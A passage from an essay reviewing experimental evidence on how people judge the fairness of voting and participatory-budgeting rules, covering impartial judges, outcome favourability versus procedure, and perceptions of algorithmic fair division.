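Under plurality Z wins, and it also wins under Borda, where Y scores only 2.5. But Y wins if $s$ is above 0.6, even though it is nobody's first choice. In the experiment, 61 per cent of the students chose Y for a group with these rankings and 38 per cent chose Z. Two of the other sets of rankings show how the answers moved as the case for compromise became stronger or weaker. (The letters here differ from those in the experiment, so that Z is always the majority's favourite and Y the compromise.)

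| How the five workers ranked the options | Y beats Z if $s$ is above | Students who chose Y |
|---|---|---|
| Three: Z, Y, X. Two: Y, X, Z | 1/3 | 86% |
| Three: Z, Y, X. Two: X, Y, Z | 3/5 | 61% |
| Four: Z, Y, X. One: X, Y, Z | 4/5 | 29% |

A majority vote would choose Z every time. Most students refused to follow the majority when two workers would have got their last choice, but most followed it when only one would have.

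Each student made decisions for 17 such sets of rankings. Ambuehl and Bernheim worked out what each of 22 rules would choose in all 17 cases and assigned each student to the rule that best matched their choices, allowing for occasional mistakes. A scoring rule with $s$ above one-half was the best match for 62.5 per cent of the students, and plurality was the best match for 1 per cent. Fewer than 5 per cent fitted the Condorcet rule, which selects the option that beats every other in a head-to-head majority vote. That figure rises to 10.6 per cent under a broader definition that covers every way of settling cases without such a winner.

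A procedure like this assigns everyone to some rule, even people who choose at random, so the quality of the match matters. The match was very good. 42 per cent of the students followed their assigned rule in all 17 cases, and the average student departed from it about as often as someone who followed it but chose at random in fewer than two cases. The researchers also searched for groups of students whose choices resembled one another more than they resembled any of the listed rules, and the largest group they found had 19 members.

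The students made similar decisions about a donation of 30 francs to a Swiss political party, again without knowing which symbol stood for which party. The rule that fitted a student's choices about work also predicted that student's choices about donations well, although the overall mix of rules differed slightly between work and donations. Samples of the general population in the United States and Sweden allocated money to charities, and their mix of rules was much like that of the Swiss students. Ambuehl and Bernheim later revised the paper as *Social preferences over ordinal outcomes* (2024), and the American Economic Review published it in May 2026. The revised version again reports that the principles are stable across domains and across countries with different political traditions.

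### Best for the group, or fair?

The students were told to choose the option they considered best for the group, and they never rated fairness. *Choosing for others*, the University of Zurich's notice about the published article, nevertheless presents the finding as showing what people consider fair. Someone could choose Y in the second row of the table because it is unfair to leave two people with their last choice, or because Y seems likely to produce the most total satisfaction, which is a reason based on welfare and requires no idea of fairness.

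There is evidence that the students considered total satisfaction. In some decisions, Ambuehl and Bernheim made one of the ranked options unavailable. The students' choices among the remaining options stayed the same if they could still see where the workers had ranked it, but often changed if the researchers also deleted it from the rankings. This makes sense if students use the extra option to guess how strongly people feel. Without X, the second row of the table shows only that three people prefer Z and two prefer Y, and no longer shows that those two ranked Z below every other option.

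A parallel study of German politicians helps separate the two reasons. For *Politicians' Social Welfare Criteria* (2023), Ambuehl, Blesse and colleagues invited all 2,588 members of Germany's federal and state parliaments, and 423 took part. The legislators saw six sets of rankings by five citizens and decided which of three unnamed political foundations should receive €30. They also estimated how much citizens would pay to bring about or prevent a donation to their own first, second or last choice.

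Like the students, the legislators cared more about sparing people their last choice than about giving them their first. If they had been maximising total satisfaction, as they themselves estimated it, they would have sided with the majority far more often. Their choices fit better with a wish to reduce inequality in satisfaction, which is closer to what most people mean by fairness. The tendency was strongest in centrist parties and weakest at both ends of the political spectrum.

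Only 16 per cent of the legislators responded. Ambuehl and colleagues weighted the answers by age, education and party, but those who responded may still be unusually interested in such questions. Reassuringly, well over a thousand members of the German public faced the same decisions and chose in much the same way, with no significant difference between the two groups.

All these experiments ask for a single option for all five people. Three of the five workers cannot be given three-fifths of a task assignment, so a judge who believes in proportional results cannot express that view. A preference for compromise suggests that judges would dislike a budget that leaves four voters in ten with nothing, but a rule can avoid this without being proportional. Evidence about proportionality has to come from choices among sets of projects.

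### Budgets chosen by outsiders

*What Should We Optimize in Participatory Budgeting?* (Rosenfeld and Talmon, 2021) asked for such choices in a study with 215 participants. In the first experiment, 60 Israeli and 40 Polish students played the manager of a shopping mall with five stores and a grant of 10 million shekels. They saw five tables, each showing the cost of five possible projects and how much each project would add to each store's revenue. For each table, they picked the most worthy of five sets of projects. The researchers deliberately kept the word "fairness" out of the instructions.

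A different rule had produced each set. One maximised the total gain, and another maximised the gain of the store that gained least. A third maximised the Nash product, which multiplies the stores' gains together. For two stores, gains of 9 and 1 have a larger sum than gains of 5 and 4 but a smaller product (9 against 20), so the Nash product favours the more balanced result. It also favours 5 and 4 over equal gains of 3 and 3, which have a product of only 9. The remaining two rules came from research on proportional representation. One, minimal transfers over costs, passes voters' unused support from one project to another. The other guarantees representation to groups of voters with similar preferences.

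| Rule that produced the chosen set | Israel | Poland |
|---|---|---|
| Nash product | 37.1% | 40.8% |
| Largest total gain | 30.7% | 29.2% |
| Best result for the store that gains least | 20.5% | 17.4% |
| Minimal transfers over costs | 7.9% | 5.7% |
| Group representation | 3.8% | 6.2% |

The two proportional rules together account for less than 12 per cent of the choices in either country, but the comparison put them at a disadvantage, so these figures are limited evidence against the view that people recognise and prefer proportional results. Both rules use approval ballots, so Rosenfeld and Talmon treated each store as approving its three most profitable projects and ignored the exact amounts in shekels. Participants could see those amounts in the table, and a set of projects that was proportional on the ballots might have looked plainly wasteful to them. The researchers also generated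 the tables at random, and with only five stores there may have been no group with common interests for a proportional rule to protect. The Method of Equal Shares was not among the five rules.

After choosing, participants ranked three principles by how important they had been to their choices. "Maximize the expected revenue boost of the mall" came first, with an average rank of about 1.5 in both countries. Balancing the gains across stores, which was meant to describe the Nash product, averaged 2.2 in Israel and 2.3 in Poland, no better than avoiding the neglect of any store. Fewer than a quarter of participants in each country ranked the principles in roughly the order that their own choices implied.

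This could mean that people don't know what guides their judgements, or just that the Nash product was poorly described. The description mentioned only balance, whereas the rule trades balance off against the total. A participant who cared most about the total and somewhat less about balance would rank the principles in that order and still choose many Nash sets, without contradiction. Rosenfeld and Talmon accept that their wording may be to blame. Either way, a city that asked residents to endorse a principle in words could end up with a rule whose results they like less than the alternatives.

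The second experiment is closer to a real budget vote. Two groups of 40 Israeli students chose improvements for a small apartment building after seeing which projects each resident approved. They again picked from five sets of projects, which differed this time in how the researchers had measured a resident's gain. In one group, where every set maximised the residents' total gain, 49 per cent of choices went to the set based on how many approved projects a resident got (the cardinality utilities of the budgeting literature). Another 40.5 per cent went to the set based only on whether a resident got at least one approved project. Only 3.3 per cent went to the set based on cost utilities, the measure behind both Zurich lists and the usual practice of funding the most-voted projects first.

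If outsiders don't think an expensive project benefits its supporters more than a cheap one, the way a rule measures benefit may matter to them as much as the choice between Greedy and MES. But the result is far from settled. In the other group, where the sets maximised the Nash product on five different examples, the cost-based measure rose to 21.6 per cent and the at-least-one measure fell to 5.8 per cent.

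### From a few examples to a rule

Because these shares vary so much from one set of examples to another, it is unclear how far they generalise. Awad, Bonnefon and colleagues (2017) faced this problem in *Experimental Assessment of Aggregation Principles in Argumentation-enabled Collective Intelligence*, a study of how groups should combine their members' opinions about conflicting arguments. In one example, ten jurors disagree about whether it was too dark for a witness to recognise a suspect. The researchers wanted to compare a rule that accepts the most popular opinion with rules that leave the group undecided if any member would object.

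Awad and colleagues saw two valid ways to compare whole rules. Researchers can explain both rules and confirm that people understand what each would do with any set of opinions, which is hard when the rules are technical. Or they can show examples, which have to cover every type of case because two rules that agree on the cases shown may differ on others. Awad and colleagues could do neither, so they claimed only to have tested the principles behind the rules, such as whether the most popular opinion should prevail.

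By this standard, the Zurich work on rankings comes close to testing whole rules, at least for very small groups. With five people and three options there are only 42 essentially different sets of rankings, and Ambuehl and Bernheim used the 17 that best distinguish the rules. Budget votes have too many possibilities to cover this way. With 24 projects and no limit on approvals, a single voter can fill in the ballot in more than 16 million ways. The mall experiment used five examples, so its results support a conclusion about balancing total gains against equality, but not about the Nash rule in general. Likewise, the Zurich students' ratings of pairs of lists cannot establish that they prefer MES in votes they were not shown.

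### Choosing a rule before knowing one's position

Another way to get impartial answers is to let people keep a stake but hide what it is. The philosopher John Rawls called this a veil of ignorance. Someone who must choose a voting rule before knowing whether they will be in the majority cannot tailor the rule to their own advantage. Unlike an outsider, they also have a strong personal reason to choose well.

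Suppose five people know that a proposal will give three of them 2 francs each and cost the other two 6 francs each. It passes under simple majority rule, although the group loses 6 francs overall. Before anyone knows who will gain, each person can expect to lose 1.20 francs on average, so even a completely selfish person should want a rule that requires four votes. If the three winners would gain 6 francs each and the two losers would lose 2 each, the same person would be content with a rule that requires three.

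In an experiment reported in *Minority Protection in Voting Mechanisms* (Engelmann, Grüner and colleagues, 2020), participants knew how the gains and losses from a policy were distributed. Before learning what they would personally gain or lose, they chose how many votes the policy would need to pass. On average they adjusted the requirement in the right direction, asking for more votes when a minority faced large losses. But they sometimes protected minorities too little or too much, and the group lost money in both cases.

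This is encouraging for anyone who hopes that citizens could choose a voting rule sensibly, but it is not clearly evidence about fairness, because in the example the selfish choice is also the one that protects the minority. Ambuehl and Bernheim note that earlier experiments behind a veil also tended to produce decisions that maximise the total. The German legislators, who chose as outsiders, instead gave up some of the total to spare people their last choice. Both kinds of respondent are impartial in that they cannot favour themselves, yet they seem to reach different answers. Attitudes to risk may explain part of the gap, because a person behind the veil is gambling with their own money and an outsider is not. What an impartial person would choose may therefore depend on how the impartiality comes about.

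People who choose among rules also have to imagine the results each rule would produce. They may choose a rule that sounds attractive but selects options they would reject if they saw them, so Ambuehl and Bernheim had their students choose results instead of procedures.

### Whether the losers would agree

In the second row of the table of rankings, 61 per cent of the students chose option Y for the workers, although three of the five workers preferred Z. The experiment doesn't show whether those three would have accepted Y, because nobody asked the workers whether the result was fair. They were included only so that the students' decisions would have real consequences. They could reasonably have complained that a majority wanted Z and that an outsider had given them an option that was nobody's favourite.

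Supporters of the view can reply that the complaint proves nothing, because people usually resent losing even an unfair advantage. This is a good reply if the aim is to find out which result is fair. It doesn't help a city that wants to know whether residents will go along with a decision, because residents, unlike the judges, have a stake in it. These experiments remove outcome favourability, which may determine whether the losers consent.

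Stakes also change how people vote, so a rule whose results impartial judges prefer can produce different results when real voters use it. A city might adopt a scoring rule with $s = 0.7$ because impartial judges prefer its results. With honest rankings from the same five people, Y scores 3.5 and beats Z, which scores 3. But if one of Z's three supporters pretends to like Y least, Y falls to 2.8, X rises to 2.7 and Z wins. The students did not face this problem because they knew the workers' real preferences. According to the revised paper, principles that make manipulation hard tend to produce results that people find unappealing.

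In the German study, members of the public underestimated how strongly politicians and other citizens prefer compromise, even though they could earn money for accurate guesses. A resident who loses out to a compromise may therefore believe that hardly anyone else would have chosen it, and might object less on learning that most outsiders would. Researchers could test this by having people choose results for strangers and later placing the same people in groups where the principle behind their choice works against them. Those who had picked Y for others would then decide whether to accept it themselves in place of Z.

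## The view that ratings mostly record who got what they wanted

Researchers look for impartial judges because people with a stake in a result may call it fair simply because they like it. On the third view, residents mostly do this when they rate their own decisions. If so, a rule would earn high ratings by giving many people something they had voted for, and a city would learn little from the ratings about whether the rule is fair.

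*Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance* (Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues, 2016) makes the most thorough case for this view, though it covers policy decisions in general, not budgets. Many procedural-justice researchers, who study how people react to the way authorities make decisions, claim that people will accept even an unwelcome decision if they think the authority reached it fairly. Esaiasson and colleagues agree that people care about fair procedures, but argue that a democratic government can't win much acceptance by changing its procedures, because people respond mainly to whether the decision went their way.

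### From procedure and result to acceptance

Researchers often use "procedural fairness" both for the procedure an authority actually followed and for people's opinion of it. Esaiasson and colleagues keep the two apart. In their causal model, the actual procedure changes perceived fairness (effect A), and perceived fairness changes decision acceptance (B). The result changes perceived fairness as well (C), because people who dislike a decision tend to think worse of how the authority made it. The result also changes acceptance directly (D), whatever people think of the procedure. The total effects on acceptance are then

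$$\text{procedure: } A \times B, \qquad \text{result: } C \times B + D.$$

The researchers also allowed for a direct effect of the procedure that does not operate through perceived fairness. Procedural-justice theory predicts no such effect, and the one they found was usually small.

For one of their experiments, they recruited 312 adults travelling by bus or train in Gothenburg. The travellers imagined that their municipality was about to decide whether to ban religious symbols in its schools, and said whether they wanted a ban. They then read what the decision was and who had made it, either residents in a referendum or expert administrators. Finally, they rated how fair the process was and how willing they were to accept and comply with the decision.

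With every measure rescaled to run from 0 to 1, a referendum raised perceived fairness by 0.285, and moving from the bottom to the top of the fairness scale was associated with 0.378 more acceptance. Multiplying the two gives an indirect effect on acceptance of 0.108, which a tiny negative direct effect reduced to a total of 0.097. Getting the result they wanted raised people's perceived fairness by 0.196 and their acceptance directly by 0.323, for a total effect on acceptance of $0.196 \times 0.378 + 0.323 = 0.397$. On the travellers' seven-point scale, getting their way raised acceptance by about 2.4 points and a referendum raised it by about 0.6.

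### Vignettes, school classes and a live controversy

Esaiasson and colleagues made 27 such comparisons. For 18 of them, they gave vignettes to travellers, school staff, political science students and high-school pupils. The other nine took place in 33 school classes with about 700 pupils. Each class received about \$290 on average and had to either donate it to Doctors Without Borders or spend it on a celebration. After about 20 minutes of discussion, the class decided by a procedure the researchers had randomly assigned.

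Fifteen of the comparisons were between a direct vote and a decision by experts or elected representatives. The other twelve changed some detail of a single arrangement, such as whether the vote was secret, whether people could discuss the proposal first, or whether representatives were chosen by election or lottery. Later the researchers repeated the comparison between a referendum and a council decision with a random sample of 1,001 Swedish adults, who read about a local ban on begging, a heated political issue in Sweden at the time.

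The first two rows below are simple averages of the published estimates, on the 0-to-1 scale. Some comparisons share respondents, so the averages are only a rough guide.

| | Perceived fairness: procedure | Perceived fairness: result | Acceptance: procedure | Acceptance: result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct vote against experts or representatives (15) | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.34 |
| Changes within one arrangement (12) | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.02 | 0.32 |
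| Begging ban, referendum against council | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.02 | 0.42 |

Esaiasson and colleagues say that the result affected acceptance about twice as much as the procedure did. That fits the comparisons where the two effects were closest, but the average difference was much larger. The result had a statistically significant total effect on acceptance in all 27 comparisons, while the procedure had one in only seven.

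The case for this view is weaker for perceived fairness than for acceptance. Letting people vote directly raised their fairness ratings almost as much as getting their way did. But changing the details of an arrangement barely affected the ratings, and this comparison is more relevant to a city choosing between Greedy and MES, since residents vote directly under both. None of the twelve comparisons varied how votes were counted, though, so they are only loosely analogous to that choice.

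The ranking of the outcome and procedure effects also depends on what the researchers compared. Respondents either won or lost outright, which is as far as favourability can vary, but most of the procedures were respectable. In one field comparison, the experimenters disliked the outcome of a class's vote and made the pupils vote again. This lowered acceptance by 0.135, one of the largest procedural effects in the set. Esaiasson and colleagues can reply that they were asking what a decent democratic government could gain by improving its procedures, and that such a government would not rerun a vote because it disliked the result.

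In a Portuguese experiment with a similar design, by contrast, the procedure mattered roughly twice as much as the outcome. Magalhães and Abril, in *Favourable outcomes, procedural fairness, and political support*, asked 939 people to imagine a mayor choosing between restoring old buildings and making public buildings accessible to disabled people. Across versions of the scenario, the mayor listened to residents or decided behind closed doors, consulted independent experts or only local politicians from the mayor's own party, and published the documents beforehand or released them afterwards on request. The standardised effects on satisfaction with the mayor's office were 0.37 to 0.48 for these differences in procedure and about 0.20 for getting the preferred project.

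Three differences between the studies could explain this. The Portuguese procedures ranged from exemplary to poor, both projects were worthy, and respondents rated the authority instead of saying whether they accepted the decision. Esaiasson and colleagues suggest that fair procedures may build trust in authorities over time even if they do little for any single decision. Magalhães and Abril recruited people through social networks, so the Portuguese sample was not random, but that seems unlikely to account for a reversal of this size.

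### How correlations between survey answers mislead

Many studies of procedural justice find that people who rate a process as fairer are also more likely to accept the decision, but these studies don't vary the procedure. Esaiasson and colleagues reviewed 500 articles in the field and found only 52 that reported experiments changing an actual procedure. Only three of those measured decision acceptance.

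The two answers would go together even if opinions about the procedure had no influence on acceptance. Winners tend to give high ratings on both questions and losers low ones. Suppose a researcher has only the two answers and uses one to predict the other. Leaving aside the small contribution of the procedure itself, the slope will be

$$B + \frac{C \times D \times \mathrm{Var}(F)}{\mathrm{Var}(P)},$$

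where $F$ is 1 for winners and 0 for losers, and $P$ is perceived fairness. The second term comes entirely from the result.

In the begging experiment, $B$ was 0.467, $C$ was 0.258 and $D$ was 0.295. If about half the respondents got their way, $\mathrm{Var}(F)$ is 0.25, and the published statistics imply that $\mathrm{Var}(P)$ was about 0.10. The slope is then roughly 0.65. Replacing the council with a referendum affected acceptance much less than this slope might suggest. It raised perceived fairness by only 0.123, which could increase acceptance by only 0.057, and a small direct effect in the opposite direction reduced the total increase to 0.024.

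Even the figure of 0.467 may be too high, because researchers can't randomly assign people's opinions. Someone who has already decided to accept a decision may call the process fair to be consistent, or may barely distinguish the question about fairness from the one about acceptance. Esaiasson and colleagues acknowledge this, and say they assumed that the influence runs only from perceived fairness to acceptance to make the test as favorable as possible to the rival theory. The estimate of the procedure's total effect doesn't depend on that assumption, because it relies only on random assignment.

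### Influence over decisions, and politicians as raters

Arnesen (2017), in *Legitimacy from Decision-Making Influence and Outcome Favourability*, came to a similar conclusion from two survey experiments with the general population. In a conference paper, *The Legitimacy of Collective Decisions*, Arnesen had proposed to vary independently whether people could influence a decision and whether it went their way, and had expected both to make the decision more legitimate. In the published experiments, respondents who got the decision they wanted found it much more acceptable than those who did not, while having influence generally made no difference. Arnesen reads this as support for "stealth democracy", the idea that citizens would prefer to be involved as little as possible. The result does not show that much, because people can want a say beforehand and still judge the decision by what it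 gives them.

Esaiasson and Öhberg (2020), in *The moment you decide, you divide*, gave large samples of Swedish politicians and citizens the same scenarios, varying both the fairness of the process and the decision. Both groups rated the process as fairer when they liked the decision, and the politicians did so more strongly. Esaiasson and Öhberg attribute the difference to the politicians' greater engagement with policy. The finding counts against the explanation that respondents fall back on the result because they know too little about procedures to judge them, since politicians work with procedures every day.

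This is a problem for a city that asks its most active residents what they think of a voting rule. Residents who spent months campaigning for a bike lane probably understand the rule best, but on this evidence they may also be the most likely to judge it by whether the lane won. That judgment can be honest, because someone convinced that the lane was the best project has some reason to suspect a procedure that rejected it.

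### Whether fair procedures matter most to losers

Procedural-justice researchers reply that a small average effect of a fair process can hide a large effect on losers. Winners have little reason to care how an authority made the decision, so a fair process might do nothing for them. The small average effect could still be valuable, because losers are the people whose acceptance is in doubt.

With $P$ now standing for the actual procedure (1 if fair, 0 if not) and $F$ for winning, the claim is that in

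$$\text{reaction} = a + pP + fF + i(P \times F)$$

the interaction term $i$ is negative. A fair procedure then improves losers' reactions by $p$ and winners' by only $p + i$. The same term reduces the effect of winning from $f$ under an unfair procedure to $f + i$ under a fair one, so "procedures matter most to losers" and "results matter least when procedures are fair" are the same claim.

Brockner and Wiesenfeld (1996), in *An Integrative Framework for Explaining Reactions to Decisions*, found this pattern in a review of 45 independent samples. One explanation is referent cognitions theory, which originally predicted the interaction, according to *High procedural fairness*. The theory holds that losers are resentful when they can easily imagine that a proper procedure would have given them a better result, which is harder to imagine when the procedure was fair. But Esaiasson and colleagues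 point out that procedural-justice research has mostly dealt with decisions about individuals, such as a refused building permit, and they also found no interaction between perceived fairness and the result in their own data. Reactions to a policy that affects everyone may be different.

Werner and Marien (2020), in *Process vs. Outcome?*, provide a more detailed test, using twelve experiments with 5,352 people. Nine reuse data that Esaiasson and colleagues collected in Sweden. The other three are Dutch experiments with between 760 and 915 participants each, who watched a short cartoon about a municipality deciding whether to open a centre for Syrian refugees, whether to hire police officers or school social workers, or which of those two services to cut. Either the council decided, or 40 randomly chosen residents discussed the question and the council followed their majority.

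Werner and Marien analysed perceived fairness, not acceptance. The appendix to *Process vs. Outcome?* reports the interaction for each experiment, though it prints the same estimates for two of them, apparently by mistake, which leaves eleven. The estimate was negative in eight of the eleven, as the theory predicts, but statistically significant in only one. That was the begging experiment, where perceived fairness differed as follows from the ratings of people who lost under a council decision:

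| | Council decided | Referendum decided |
|---|---|---|
| Lost | 0 (baseline) | +0.20 |
| Won | +0.33 | +0.39 |

In the largest single sample, and the only one that represented the adult population of Sweden, a referendum raised losers' ratings by 0.20 and winners' by only 0.06. However, the Dutch experiments were nearly as large, and their estimates of the interaction ranged from −0.04 to 0.01. In Portugal, Magalhães and Abril found that perceived fairness significantly weakened the effect of the result in one of three comparisons, the one about publishing documents. Magalhães and Conraria (2018), in *Procedural Fairness, the Economy, and Support for Political Authorities*, report that the interaction seems to extend to politics, where impartial government changed how strongly economic performance affected support for governing parties. Overall, the interaction appears in some political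 settings and not in others, so a city can't count on a fair procedure to raise losers' ratings more than winners'.

### What participation does for the losers

Werner and Marien emphasise that a fair process can benefit losers as much as winners, in which case there is no interaction between process and outcome. In all twelve experiments, people rated the participatory process as fairer than the decision by representatives or experts, even when they disliked the outcome. Among the losers in the three Dutch experiments, the citizens' forum raised perceived fairness by 0.09, 0.24 and 0.09.

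In the refugee-centre experiment, winners rated the process 0.13 higher than losers did, both when the council decided and when the residents did. Participation therefore failed if it was meant to stop people's ratings from depending on whether they had won. Werner and Marien argue that the proper comparison is with the decisions councils make now, and by that standard the losers are better off.

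The Dutch comparison may overstate how much participation improves perceived fairness, though. The cartoon's narrator first told all respondents that some people wanted a citizens' forum, then told those in the council condition that the municipality had decided not to organise one. Those respondents were therefore rating a council that had refused a request for participation. They might have rated a council decision as fairer if nobody had raised the idea of a forum.

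The apparent conflict with Esaiasson and colleagues arises partly because the researchers analysed different answers. Averaged over the twelve experiments, participation raised perceived fairness by 0.17 and winning raised it by 0.21, so neither dominates. But it is harder to get losers to accept a decision than to rate the process more favourably. In the begging experiment, the referendum improved losers' view of the process but hardly changed average acceptance. *Matter of Life or Death*, an experiment with 1,243 people in Finland on a parliamentary decision about euthanasia, also reports that outcome favourability mattered most for perceived legitimacy, though involving experts and citizens helped.

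How much people mind losing also varies with the issue. When the Dutch municipality could afford either more police officers or more social workers, winning raised perceived fairness by only 0.04, compared with 0.24 for the citizens' forum. Both options were improvements, so the losing side still got something good. Most participatory budgeting votes are more like this choice than like a ban on begging or religious symbols, so favourability may matter less for them than the Swedish averages imply.

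### Comparing rules that produce different winners

These experiments did not compare aggregation rules, but their findings create a problem for studies that do. When Greedy and MES select different projects from the same ballots, different residents get what they wanted. If residents rate one rule's result as fairer, this may be only because more of them got something from it.

In the ten-voter example, Greedy funds two approved projects for each of six voters and none for the other four, while MES funds exactly one for everybody. Suppose these voters care only about their own projects. Their fairness rating rises by $g_1$ if one of their projects wins and by $g_2$ if two do. The average rise is $0.6g_2$ under Greedy and $g_1$ under MES, so MES gets the higher average rating if

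$$g_1 > 0.6\,g_2.$$

This holds whenever the second project adds less than two-thirds as much as the first, which is quite plausible if people mainly want to avoid getting nothing. If the first project adds 0.24, like a win in the direct-vote comparisons, and the second adds nothing, MES leads by 0.096, or about 0.4 points on a five-point scale, even if nobody in the group has thought about proportionality. The Zurich students rated MES about 0.6 points higher, but favourability probably explains little of that difference, since they were rating other people's budgets and their ratings of the MES list were unrelated to their own gain.

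But if researchers showed these voters both lists and asked which was fairer, Greedy would win six to four. The rule with the higher average rating can therefore lose a head-to-head choice, even when every respondent judges only by personal gain.

Adjusting statistically for each voter's gain doesn't always solve the problem. In the example, every voter gets either no projects or two under Greedy and exactly one under MES, so no voter under one rule has the same gain as a voter under the other. Any adjustment would depend on what the researchers assumed about $g_1$ and $g_2$. Gains overlap more in real elections, but voters with equal gains under two rules may still differ in other ways, such as how popular their tastes are.

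It is safer to separate the effects of the rule and the result in the design of the experiment. Researchers need to ask respondents which projects they want, and how much, before showing them any result. They can then vary the rule and the result independently. Greedy and MES choose the same projects from some sets of ballots, so researchers can truthfully tell half the respondents that one rule produced the list and half that the other did. Everyone's gain is then the same under both rules, and any difference in the ratings must come from the rule or the way the researchers described it. To measure the effect of favourability, researchers can keep the rule fixed and randomise which projects win. If every respondent sees the same result, as in the Portuguese experiment, the winners are the people who already preferred it, and they may differ from the losers in other respects.

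Esaiasson and colleagues define a favourable outcome as any outcome that a person prefers, for whatever reason. Someone who opposes a congestion charge because it hurts poor drivers therefore counts as a loser if the charge goes ahead. Likewise, a resident who wants every group to get a share of the budget counts as a winner when MES provides it. Under this definition, a preference for proportional results is one kind of favourability, so the first view becomes part of the third. The two views lead to different predictions only if favourability means what respondents get from their own ballots.

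Researchers can then hold that gain fixed and change what other people get. For instance, voter 8 could rate two lists that both fund project C. One spends the rest of the money on A, so everyone gets something they wanted, while the other spends it on something that only voters 7, 9 and 10 wanted, so six people get nothing. If voter 8 rates the first list as fairer, personal gain can't be the reason. The four-country election experiment gives stronger evidence that ratings reflect more than personal gain, because supporters of large parties were less satisfied with the rules when their own party received extra seats.

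Testing whether a rule helps losers in particular requires a much larger sample than measuring its overall effect. This test estimates an interaction, which is a difference between two differences, each based on only part of the sample. In the begging experiment, the standard error was 0.02 for the effect of the referendum and 0.04 for the interaction, so estimating the interaction as precisely as the effect would have taken about four times as many people. A proportional rule also tends to leave fewer losers to survey, and in the ten-voter example MES leaves none.

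## The view that voice, explanation and the use of an algorithm shape the ratings

A resident who loses a vote may still call it fair because officials listened to everyone, applied the same rules to all and explained the result. On the fourth view, fairness and trust ratings depend mainly on such treatment. Its supporters can grant that people accept a decision mostly because they like it, since procedures affect fairness ratings more than acceptance. If this view is right, a city could raise the ratings of Greedy or MES without changing which projects it funds.

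### What makes a procedure seem fair

The idea grew out of research on legal disputes. John Thibaut and Laurens Walker argued in *Procedural Justice* (1975) that people will let a judge decide their case if they keep control over how they present it, because that control makes a just result more likely. Tom Tyler and Allan Lind later argued that people also value being heard for its own sake, as a sign that the authority regards them as full members of the group. When speaking cannot change the decision, it should still improve people's ratings if they take being heard as a sign of respect, but not if they want a voice only for its influence.

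Gerald Leventhal drew up a broader list of criteria in 1980. A fair procedure treats people consistently, keeps out the decision-maker's own interests, uses accurate information, allows people to correct mistakes, represents the groups it affects and meets basic ethical standards. Greedy and MES do about equally well on most of these. Both treat every ballot alike, and officials can recount the votes under either, though residents would find an error harder to spot under MES. MES probably does better on representation, because Greedy can leave a large minority with nothing it asked for. Someone who rates MES higher for that reason is judging the procedure and also expressing a preference for proportional results, so the fourth view overlaps with the first here.

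*The Fairness Fair* (Hosseini, 2024) gives an example of how a procedure could matter even when it produces a slightly worse result. Three people take turns picking from four items, and the first person also gets the last item. The first person values two of the items equally and happens to take the one the second person wants most, so the second person gets an item worth 8 to them instead of 9. Swapping these two items would make the second person better off and nobody worse off. Yet Hosseini suggests that people may think the original division is fairer because it came from taking turns.

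### A discussion or an algorithm

Most people can see why taking turns is fair, but they may not see why an algorithm is fair, even when there is a proof that it is. Lee and Baykal (2017), in *Algorithmic Mediation in Group Decisions*, tested this with 103 people, in 33 groups of two to five, who had to divide chores in a kitchen laboratory. Sixteen groups used Spliddit, a website that applies fair-division algorithms to everyday problems. Each member privately told the site how many times they would do one chore to avoid doing another, and the site used these answers to give everyone an equal load. The other 17 groups had ten minutes to divide the chores through discussion. Everyone then did their assigned chores.

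On a seven-point scale, people in the discussion groups rated the fairness of their own share 6.0 on average, and those who had used Spliddit rated it 4.76. The gap was wider for the fairness of the whole division, which the discussion groups also rated 6.0 on average. The paper prints the Spliddit average for that question as 4 with a standard error of 4.31, which must be a misprint. The test statistic fits an average of 4.31, so the gap was about 1.7 points, which is very large for a comparison with an algorithm that guarantees equal workloads.

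Lee and Baykal's experiment supports the importance of voice and consent more clearly than any effect of the algorithm itself, so it doesn't show that people simply dislike algorithms. The discussion groups could see what others wanted, offer to compromise and agree to the final division, while Spliddit users did none of this. In the interviews, people who had talked often said that a division was fair because everyone had volunteered for their chores. One who had ended up with more work than expected said that it was nobody's fault.

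People who said they usually lead or influence groups rated the divisions reached by discussion as much fairer overall than Spliddit's, whereas those with little influence rated the two about the same. This difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.05), but it is a reason for caution about letting a town meeting settle a budget, because the people who speak most may be the ones most convinced that the meeting was fair. Lee and Baykal had also expected people who could program to rate the algorithm more favorably. If anything, the programmers thought their own share less fair than other Spliddit users did.

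An earlier study by Lee and Baykal helps explain the complaints. In it, 55 people used Spliddit to divide rent, chores, snacks or the credit for winning a game. Fairness ratings averaged about 5 out of 7, but 30 per cent of participants rated their own result at the midpoint or below, and 36 per cent rated the group's result that low. Many wanted everyone to get the same amount, while the algorithm tried to give people what they had asked for. Others had trouble expressing their wishes as numbers. On the chores page, people compared every chore with one that the site picked at random, and those who hated that chore gave extreme answers that skewed the whole group's division. In the terms used for budget votes, the chores problem is a fault in the ballot format, not in the aggregation rule.

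Some participants preferred the algorithm. Nine of the 55 said it was fairer because it was objective, and 14 liked being spared an awkward conversation, such as telling a teammate that they had contributed little. A city can't hold a ten-minute discussion with thousands of residents, but it might be able to add some of the benefits of discussion to an algorithm. Lee, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *Procedural Justice in Algorithmic Fairness*, let groups adjust an algorithm's division after seeing it, and this raised perceived fairness. A city could do something similar with a budget by publishing a provisional list and letting residents propose changes, although an organised group might then undo any protection the algorithm had given to a minority.

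### When the word "algorithm" matters

Outside group decisions, many researchers have kept a decision the same and changed only whether a person or an algorithm made it. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Starke, Baleis and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 39 studies, 14 of which compared decisions by people and algorithms. The published version (2022) covers 58 studies, nearly all from Western democracies.

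The results of the 14 comparisons conflict. Several found that people considered human decisions fairer, especially in hiring and criminal justice, mainly because they thought an algorithm would ignore context and anything hard to quantify. Others found the reverse, for instance in university admissions, and some found no difference. The label also seems to shift ratings on some of Leventhal's criteria in opposite directions. In a German and American experiment that Starke and colleagues describe, people rated algorithms as more consistent than human decision-makers but less personable.

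The type of task explains part of the conflict. *Understanding perception of algorithmic decisions* (Lee, 2018) described four managerial decisions to people online and varied whether an algorithm or a human manager had made them. People thought both equally fair for tasks that need only mechanical skills, but thought the algorithm less fair for tasks that need human judgement. Another study in the review found that people considered algorithms fairer than humans for simple decisions and less fair for complex ones. Ratings also depend on who the human decision-makers are. In an American study of policing, Black respondents rated automated decisions as fairer than human ones only when few of the human decision-makers were Black.

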